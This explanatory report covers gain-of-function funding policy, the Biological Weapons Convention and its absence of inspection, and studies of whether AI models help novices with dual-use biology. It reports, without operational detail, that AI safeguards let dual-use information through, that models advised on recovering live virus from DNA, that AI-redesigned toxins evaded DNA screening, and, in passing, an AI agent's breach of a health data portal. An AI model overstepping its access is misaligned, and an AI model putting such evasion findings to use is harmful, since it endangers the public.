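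The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH soon stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June it ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to a Chinese report carried by Huxiu. Some scientists considered those pauses excessive because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

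The 120 days ran out in early September 2025 with no new policy, and Reason (2025) reported that critics of the research were losing confidence that one would come. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

### The July 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) now refuses to fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening a vaccine, changing an agent's host range and recreating an extinct pathogen. They closely follow the seven effects that triggered extra scrutiny under a 2012 policy on dual-use research. The new policy covers every biological agent, rather than the 15 pathogens and toxins covered in 2012, and bans funding for work that officials could previously approve.

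Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, they and a committee at their institution prepare an assessment and a plan to keep the work from meeting it. A single federal board then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists said needed no review, which partly fixes the referral problem GAO identified. A scientist who finds during a project that it may meet the definition must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists or institutions that violate these rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

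Privately funded research remains the largest gap in the policy. An institution that takes federal life-science funding must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop the work. A company without federal money does not have to report anything. Purely computational research is also generally allowed, even if it produces a design for a new pathogen, but the policy applies once scientists propose to make that pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in biology without banning its use in hazardous projects.

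The government gave agencies until 18 October to set up the board and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), said that projects already paused would stay paused until both were in place.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objects that the policy's broad categories could stop work needed to respond to outbreaks. Experts disagree about how much would be lost. Of the eight GAO interviewed for its 2026 report, seven agreed that gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Seven also agreed that it poses risks. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from a gain-of-function experiment. One expert believed that the COVID-19 pandemic had, and the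 pandemic's origin is still contested.

### A vaccine that spreads by itself

Scientists use "gain of function" for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most such changes are harmless. Policymakers want to regulate the small part of this work that is dangerous, but they have never found a reliable way to distinguish it from the rest.

One example in GAO's 2026 report is a 2016 study that discussed an Ebola vaccine for African wildlife. The vaccine would spread from animal to animal, so nobody would have to catch and inject each one. If it worked, fewer animals would carry Ebola and fewer people would catch it from them. The experiments did not make Ebola more likely to jump to people, but GAO counted them as gain-of-function research of concern because they increased the infectiousness of a pathogen known to infect people.

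The 2017 framework would probably not have covered the vaccine, because it applied to pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, and it exempted vaccine development. It is less clear whether the 2026 policy would cover it. A self-spreading vaccine has increased transmissibility, one of the seven listed outcomes, so the decision would depend on whether it could cause "significant negative societal consequences". Reviewers would have to guess how the vaccine might evolve over many generations in wild animals. They are also supposed to weigh the possible medical benefit, and people who agree on the biology could weigh it differently.

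A more precise definition would help with some cases. A list of named pathogens is easy to apply, but it misses new ones. A definition based on outcomes covers new pathogens, but someone has to predict the result that the experiment is meant to find. Lipsitch thinks the 2026 policy could be either too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

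### The comparison with testing AI models

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Like the ferret experiments, these tests produce knowledge about a hazard in order to reduce it, and testers may have to bring out the behaviour they are worried about.

*Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, a satire by the virologist Rasmussen (2026), retells recent incidents at AI companies as leaks from virology laboratories. In one episode, escaped viruses infect the government of Australia, representing an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health data portal. Rasmussen complains that virologists work under outside rules while AI companies largely supervise themselves. That complaint is fair, but the claim that virologists do not take catastrophic risks is hard to reconcile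 with the worries behind the 2014 pause. The satire also addresses AI companies' conduct in general rather than capability tests in particular.

Testing whether an AI tool can design a more dangerous pathogen could itself involve gain-of-function research, because the tool produces only a prediction and the direct way to check it is to make the pathogen. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) argues that nobody should do this merely to measure the tool, because a small laboratory mistake could have very large consequences. It accepts that estimates of how much AI adds to biological risk will therefore stay imprecise.

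The comparison with gain-of-function research is weaker for most tests of AI models. Scientists had to create the ferret-transmissible viruses, whereas developers usually test models they have already trained for other purposes. Epstein's "No Blue Sky" principle would allow such tests, since the public would face the hazard anyway if the developer released the model untested. The comparison is closer when testers deliberately make a model more dangerous, and such a model needs guarding, much as a modified virus does. In 2025, for example, OpenAI trained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what someone misusing the models could achieve.

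The results of testing an AI model are also easier to separate from instructions for misuse. A developer can report that a model gave a novice substantial help without publishing the model's answers, while in the H5N1 papers the important finding was largely the list of mutations. A developer that finds a dangerous capability can also add safeguards or withhold the model. Virologists have no such control over a wild virus, so their findings help only if health agencies can use them. Both differences make the case for testing AI models stronger than the case for enhancing pathogens.

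The American review system would be difficult to copy for AI because it depends on federal grants, and private companies pay for most of the leading models. Rules tied to federal funding leave a gap in biology for privately funded research, and in AI they would miss nearly the whole field. Developers also run many of their tests after training, when the model already exists, roughly as NSABB received the H5N1 papers after the experiments were done. In an earlier review, reviewers would have to predict from the plan for a training run what the model will be able to do.

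## The Biological Weapons Convention and the absence of inspection

American funding rules do not bind a foreign government that wants to turn diseases into weapons. The main international treaty against that is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and has been in force since March 1975. It bans an entire class of weapon, which the NPT does not, and 189 states have joined. But it has no inspectors, so the main risk for a member that breaks it is exposure by spies or defectors.

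### A ban based on purpose

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Peaceful purposes include protection, so a government may study anthrax to defend its soldiers against it. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

Article I applies a test of purpose, usually called the general purpose criterion, instead of listing forbidden organisms. According to *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025), the negotiators made the criterion broad so that it would still apply as biology changed. The treaty would not need an amendment to cover a virus invented next year.

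The drawback is that the same work can be lawful or unlawful, depending on its purpose. Suppose a government factory grows the anthrax bacterium. This is legal if the government wants a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if the government plans to spray the bacteria over a city, even if nobody has built a sprayer yet. Vaccine makers normally use a weakened strain, so a dangerous one is a clue, but they also need a dangerous strain to test whether the vaccine works. The amount is another clue, since tests take grams and a tonne of dried spores would be very hard to explain. For amounts in between, an outsider depends heavily on what the owner says the bacteria are for.

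Defensive research makes it even harder to tell protection from weapons work. Borkar and colleagues point out that the tools used to defend against a new engineered pathogen could also create it. If a government makes a small amount of a new agent to test its vaccines, its rivals may sincerely doubt that the work is defensive, even if the government sincerely believes it is.

### Why there is no significant quantity

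The IAEA can define a significant quantity because plutonium does not reproduce. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a store 8 kg short, but a thief needs only one vial of bacteria, and the laboratory can regrow what it lost. With enough food and space, a bacterium that divides every half hour could have about 280 trillion descendants after a day.

Biological stocks are also easy to destroy and replace. A government expecting inspectors could kill its cultures, keep a vial in a freezer elsewhere, and start again after the inspectors left, so an empty storeroom is weak evidence of compliance. A government that destroyed its plutonium would have to spend months or years making more.

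The equipment is at least as common as the organisms. Breweries, dairies and drug companies all use fermenters. Around 2000, in a Pentagon test called Project Bacchus, a team bought commercial equipment and built a small working plant in Nevada. The purchases did not reveal the project. The plant made only harmless bacteria.

*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a hidden weapons programme. Iraq is the best evidence against that view. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors could go anywhere in the country. Iraq told them that its al-Hakam plant made animal feed and pesticide. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to feed bacterial cultures,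 when its hospitals needed far less than a tonne a year. Iraq could not explain where the medium had gone, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological warfare agents.

This was a kind of material accounting, applied to the growth medium instead of the germs. But it took four years, and the inspectors had powers that Iraq had accepted only after losing a war. A more careful government could also have made its own medium.

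### Declarations, a staff of four and the Security Council

Instead of undergoing inspections, members are supposed to submit annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures. These cover research centres, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws and past weapons work, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

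Participation has been rising, but many members still submit no declaration. CBW Events (2025), a reporting service run by the researcher Richard Guthrie, counted 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025 the support unit had received 108 for that year, or 57% of the membership. Nobody checks the declarations for accuracy. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, and a shortage of analysis among the declarations' weaknesses. Declarations are still of some use, because a government that lies in one makes a specific statement that a defector or a satellite photograph could later contradict.

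The support unit began work in August 2007, 32 years after the treaty came into force. Its four staff organise meetings, collect the declarations and encourage more states to join. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introduction to the treaty with figures from 2024, gives its annual budget as just over $2.1 million. The IAEA has around 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million, although it does much besides safeguards. Even the smaller sum is not secure. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) reported that in March 2017 the British, Russian and American ambassadors warned other members that, because of unpaid dues, there was only enough money to cover the unit's staff contracts until the end of April.

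A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or, under Article VI, complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The Council's five permanent members all belong to the treaty, and each can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. The first complaint under Article VI came in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of carrying out military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

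Fluegel describes Russia's claims about these laboratories as disinformation. But there was no trusted body to visit the laboratories and report, so the accused states could only deny the charge. Besides exposing dishonest governments, inspection would protect honest ones from false accusations.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the treaty's three depositary governments, responsible for keeping its official text. The Soviet Union was also the treaty's worst violator. In the early 1970s, as the treaty was opening for signature, Soviet leaders approved a large expansion of their biological weapons work. Much of this work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

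The cover was well chosen, because a real drug industry needs the same buildings, equipment and specialists. An accident nearly exposed the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed about 70 people in the city, according to Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980, but anthrax does spread through meat, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible. A team led by Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson settled the matter only in 1994, after Russia had let it into the city. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

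Proof of a large Soviet programme came from people inside it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described work far larger than Western governments had suspected. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that made little sense for medicine, including chambers for testing explosions, but their hosts denied having a weapons programme.

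After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and in April 1992 ordered an end to the programme. Later that year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States and provided much more detail. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. According to Patrick and Barton, the American government believes that Russia still has an offensive programme and that North Korea has one too.

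The programme had run for more than fourteen years under the treaty before Pasechnik's defection. It is hard to say how much sooner inspectors would have exposed it. The 1991 visits suggest that experts could recognise suspicious equipment, but Pasechnik had told them where to go and what to look for.

### The protocol talks, 1995 to 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi cases persuaded many governments that the treaty needed verification. Government experts studied possible methods in 1992 and 1993, and in 1995 members began negotiating a protocol, an addition to the treaty that would bind the countries that joined it. In spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a complete text of about 200 pages.

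Tóth's text would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. Officials from a new international organisation would have visited a limited number of these each year, some chosen at random. If one state accused another of a violation, investigators could have gone to the suspected site, declared or not, provided the organisation's governing council allowed it.

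In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that further changes could not save it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would do little to deter a government that wanted biological weapons. Visits could expose secrets of American biodefence and of drug companies, whose production strains and manufacturing processes may be worth a great deal. American officials also feared that other states would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment. These objections fit together reasonably well, because if visits are unlikely to catch a cheat, even modest harm to honest companies is hard to justify.

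Supporters of the protocol, including most of America's allies, replied that it was meant to make cheating harder and that nobody had expected it to prove compliance. A government could not safely use a declared vaccine plant for weapons if visitors might arrive, so it would have to build a secret site, with its own staff and supplies, which intelligence agencies might notice. The Soviet Union had used this kind of civilian cover, which visits would have made riskier.

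Critics of the American position could point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, whose inspectors visit private chemical plants under rules that let owners shield commercial secrets from view. This is a good answer to the worry about confidentiality, but the chemical treaty is easier to verify, because chemicals do not multiply and a missing tonne still shows up as a shortfall. The critics also complained that American negotiators had insisted on fewer declarations and weaker visits, and then rejected the protocol for being weak.

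The American objection to the visits was strongest for small hidden programmes of the Bacchus type, which the visits would probably have missed, and weaker for large ones. But the alternative to Tóth's text was no verification at all, and the United States never showed that this was better at catching cheats.

The talks worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped them. CBW Events (2025) notes that without the consensus rule the negotiators could have carried on, as several delegates wanted. A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry and biodefence programme, though other states might have joined later.

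### The working group since 2022

Verification stayed off the agenda for two decades. Members returned to it for several reasons, including Russia's accusations against the United States and Ukraine (Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024). In December 2022 a review conference created a working group to propose measures, including legally binding ones, to strengthen the treaty. The group's seven topics range from compliance and verification to scientific cooperation and finances.

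The working group was meant to finish by the end of 2025, if possible, but did not. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) records that delegates at the annual meeting that December could not agree on a programme of work or even on rules of procedure. The meeting closed on the first of its three days. CBW Events (2025) reported that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia, whose objections had prevented agreement.

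The ninth session, in August 2026, went better. By its end, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates the progress, because the agreement on each paragraph is provisional and the remaining disputes are among the hardest. If the whole report fails, no state has to stand by any of it. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, singles out the dispute over export controls, which some states see as a barrier to peaceful science and others as a sovereign right. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) adds that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in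 the passages on verification.

Agreement on the draft would not bring inspectors soon, because its provisions on verification would mainly set up another working group to discuss possible measures. The draft would also create a body to advise on new science and another to promote cooperation, both of which could start earlier. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and members would be back where they were in 2021.

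The group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, leaving it five days to finish its work. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates by video that AI risked greatly increasing the threat from biological weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). The next review conference, in 2027, is due to consider the group's work.

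### The proposal to verify with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the United States had stopped the protocol. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel, and NTI welcomed it.

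Little has followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on The Trench by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, describes an American lunchtime event in Geneva that December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He said AI might eventually support verification too but did not explain how. When he returned to verification at the end, he did not mention AI. The United States had given the working group no paper explaining the system.

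AI could plausibly help with analysis. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that it could process more verification data than human analysts, and do so faster. Fluegel suggests scanning public information for signs of secret programmes. For example, a system might detect that an institute missing from a country's declaration buys large fermenters and employs specialists in dangerous pathogens who have stopped publishing.

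Somebody would still have to investigate the sites that an AI system flagged. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant sites, five of which do illegal work, and the system flags 90% of the illegal sites and 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag four or five guilty sites and about 100 innocent ones. That would be an excellent result for an inspectorate, which could visit them all in a year, but the convention has no inspectorate and gives nobody the right to visit. The system's real error rates would also be hard to measure, because there are few known weapons programmes to test it on. A government that knew which signs the system used could avoid them.

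A state accused by an American AI system would also have good reason to distrust the data and the model, and speakers at the Geneva event avoided a question about how to maintain confidence in such a system. Fluegel concludes that AI will not solve the verification problem by itself, and that the speech matters more as a political opening. That opening looked rather small by August 2026, when American delegates were questioning the term "legally-binding".

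### Whether the norm restrained anyone

Guthrie argues in CBW Events that the convention has been an underlying success, because biological weapons did not become as widespread over the past half-century as many commentators feared, and that the convention played a major part in this. Guthrie is probably right about the limited spread, but the convention's role is harder to establish because several states had their own reasons not to pursue biological weapons.

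The United States is the clearest case of a country that gave up biological weapons for reasons other than the treaty. President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Germs can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence. Britain had given up its offensive programme in the 1950s. The treaty made it awkward for either country to start again, but it was not why they stopped. It also failed to stop some governments that wanted the weapons. The Soviet Union ran a programme as a member, as did South Africa, on a small scale, in the 1980s. Iraq ran one after signing the treaty, which it did not ratify until 1991.

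Some evidence suggests that the norm still mattered. No government today claims a right to biological weapons, whereas nine have nuclear weapons and most of them say so openly. The Soviet Union spent heavily to hide its programme, and the treaty gave Britain and the United States a legal ground for confronting Gorbachev about it. Members must also ban the weapons in their own law, so a scientist asked to work on them is being asked to take part in a crime. These pressures seem most likely to work on governments with only a mild interest in the weapons. The lack of inspection makes cheating easier and also harder to detect, so nobody knows how many governments these pressures failed to restrain.

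A promise that nobody can check also fails to reassure the other side. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret, despite Nixon's renunciation. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation, as part of the exchange that had brought Western experts to Biopreparat. He concluded that the American weapons programme had ended. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report that said the opposite.

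## Skill and DNA synthesis as practical barriers in biology

The lack of inspectors would be far more dangerous without two practical barriers, both of which AI could weaken. The first is that making a biological weapon takes skill as well as access to scientific journals. The governments and groups that tried to make one found the work slow and unreliable, partly because written methods left out much of what their staff needed to know. The second is that someone who wants to build a pathogen from its genetic sequence needs DNA, which laboratories commonly buy from companies that can refuse an order.

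### Tacit knowledge in the Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) draws on interviews with people who worked in the Soviet and American weapons programmes. It concludes that biological weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and that the results rarely match the investment. The main obstacles were the need for tacit knowledge and for an organisation that could build it up and pass it on.

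Some tacit knowledge can be put into words, but often only after two people have worked side by side and one has noticed what the other does differently. Some of it is unconscious. A team also knows things that no single member fully knows, and this knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley retells a Soviet case that shows how much skill can matter. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed protocols to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work with them. It then took three more years to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. The transfer took five years in all, and the finished weapon differed from the original. Conditions were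 about as favourable as one could expect, since the designers wanted the plant to succeed and the state was paying.

Secrecy made such problems worse, because it kept scientists from talking to one another. Leaders of covert programmes also tended to choose people for loyalty. In Iraq the regime replaced professional scientists with party loyalists, according to one of the four reviews of the book in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016). Another reviewer, Philip Egert, applies the argument to the dispute over H5N1. One of the two ferret studies took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and Egert doubts that an eight-page article could convey what the team had learned. If so, the published paper helped amateurs less than its critics feared, although an experienced virologist would have needed less help.

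Aum Shinrikyo is the main example of a non-state group that tried to make biological weapons. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, but lacked practical skill with bacteria. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult sprayed large amounts of liquid around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. It had probably never obtained a dangerous strain.

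The cult did kill people with the nerve agent sarin. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed cult members, thought the difference between its chemical and biological weapons results was not a coincidence. He said a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon but needs a "hands-on feel" for growing bacteria (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). Bleek is more cautious, because the cult failed at least partly through bungling and a later group might be more careful.

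In 1990 police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from cases like this that inspections for biological weapons would disrupt secret programmes even if they never caught anyone. The United States objected to the 2001 protocol on the grounds that visits would seldom expose a cheat, which leaves out this disruption.

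### How high the skill barrier is

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book favourably, notes that it never defines success. Armies wanted weapons that were precise and predictable and would not harm their own troops. Someone bent on mass killing doesn't need those qualities. Hymans cites the 1979 Sverdlovsk leak, which he thinks could have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet by the book's account, the Soviet Union began large-scale tests of its anthrax weapon only in the late 1980s. A programme can therefore fail by military standards and still be extremely dangerous. However, the leaked anthrax came from a military plant, so the accident is weak evidence of what amateurs could make.

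Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. They estimate that it takes weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole protocol reliably, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year.

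Both sides accept that expert judgement is hard to acquire and disagree mainly about how often an attacker would need it. The staff at Stepnogorsk needed a great deal, but they were trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale. Students, unlike attackers, usually have a teacher nearby and no reason to hide their work.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that AI models can put the important parts of such work into words. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. This is weak evidence about biology if Danzig is right about the difference between chemicals and bacteria. They also questioned three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. The test covered only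 the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether a novice could have carried them out.

### Trials of AI help for novices

AI models overtook specialists on written tests some time ago. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a good score shows only that the model can answer the questions, and the person using it still has to ask the right ones, recognise bad answers and do the laboratory work by hand.

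Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested the first two of these steps. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use AI models from the first half of 2025, and the comparison group had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts without AI.

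The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not using the models' full capabilities. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The study was fairly small, with 57 people, and they knew whether they were supposed to have AI help, which may have affected their effort. A few also found some of the questions online. The difference is large enough that these weaknesses probably do not explain all of it.

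*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

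The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

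Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded more often at growing human cells (69% to 55%) and did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis designed after the results were in, they combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also consistent with no benefit.

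The trial was planned around much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The respondents were also too optimistic about the novices, forecasting 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

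Over the eight weeks, participants using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty was in seeing how to do something.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to identify a cause of the novices' failures other than a lack of tacit knowledge. The models had often given them bad advice. One task began with a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a workable plan. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate among those with a workable plan was 41%.

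That figure may overstate the novices' ability, since people who spot a bad plan may also be better at lab work. But it does mean that the quality of the models was part of the barrier, and that quality has improved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. Most of the models in the trial are now about a year and a half old, and those that Brent and McKelvey tested are older.

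The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Unlike an attacker, the novices were given a fully equipped laboratory with materials in stock, did not have to hide their work, and did the tasks separately rather than combining them into one project. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and get help from friends.

### Automated laboratories

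Machines are starting to take over the manual work that remains even with better advice. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. The person making the request doesn't need to know how to do the experiment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they can also begin to operate the specialised software biologists use for design.

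Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s people have claimed each new technique would remove the need for expertise, and that each time the need remained. She adds that a novice cannot tell when an AI model is wrong, and that even correct instructions have to be adapted to local conditions. The point about errors was true of the 2025 trial but matters less as models make fewer of them. The point about local conditions is stronger, because after design a weapon must still be produced, stored and released, and no trial of novices has tested those stages.

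Automation may reduce the protection that comes from scarce skill, but it may also create a new point of control, because the owner of an automated laboratory can check customers and refuse work. Companies that make DNA to order can already do both.

### How a DNA order is checked

A biologist who needs a particular gene can type its sequence into a company's website and receive the DNA by post. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call synthesis a "key choke point" because it is the step that turns a digital design into physical DNA.

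A company that screens its orders first checks that the customer exists and has a legitimate use for the DNA. Software then compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", mainly from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. If the software finds a match, an employee reviews the order and may ask the customer what it is for, since many matches are innocent. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company can refuse the order. The American framework of 2024 also calls for companies to report suspicious orders to the FBI and keep records, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

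Records of DNA orders matter even when an order goes through, because investigators could later use them to trace who bought a piece of DNA. Customer checks matter because they don't depend on recognising the sequence, which AI has made harder.

### The test with AI-redesigned proteins

A gene is the instruction for making a protein, and different sequences can produce proteins that do much the same thing. AI design tools can propose such sequences, which is useful in medicine. Researchers at Microsoft wondered whether the tools could also rewrite a toxin so that screening software would not recognise it.

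The researchers first tried this in 2023 with ricin, a plant toxin. They sent redesigned sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all the potentially harmful ones passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Greg McKelvey, the White House's biosecurity lead at the time, advised them not to circulate the paper. He later co-wrote the study of AI guidance on viruses.

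The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The team, which included people from Microsoft, DNA companies and makers of screening software, used AI tools to produce altered versions of proteins of concern and ran them through existing screening programs. Thousands went undetected, according to Microsoft's summary (2025). The software makers then updated their programs, which caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, as the trade publication GlobalSpec reported.

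The improvement is smaller than a rise from almost nothing to 97% because the two figures measure different things. The near-total failure in 2023 concerned one toxin at four companies, while the 97% covers only the sequences that the researchers judged most dangerous. The sequences were also computer predictions, so it is unclear how many would produce a working toxin. Finding out would require making them, which raises the same objection as making a pathogen to test an AI tool.

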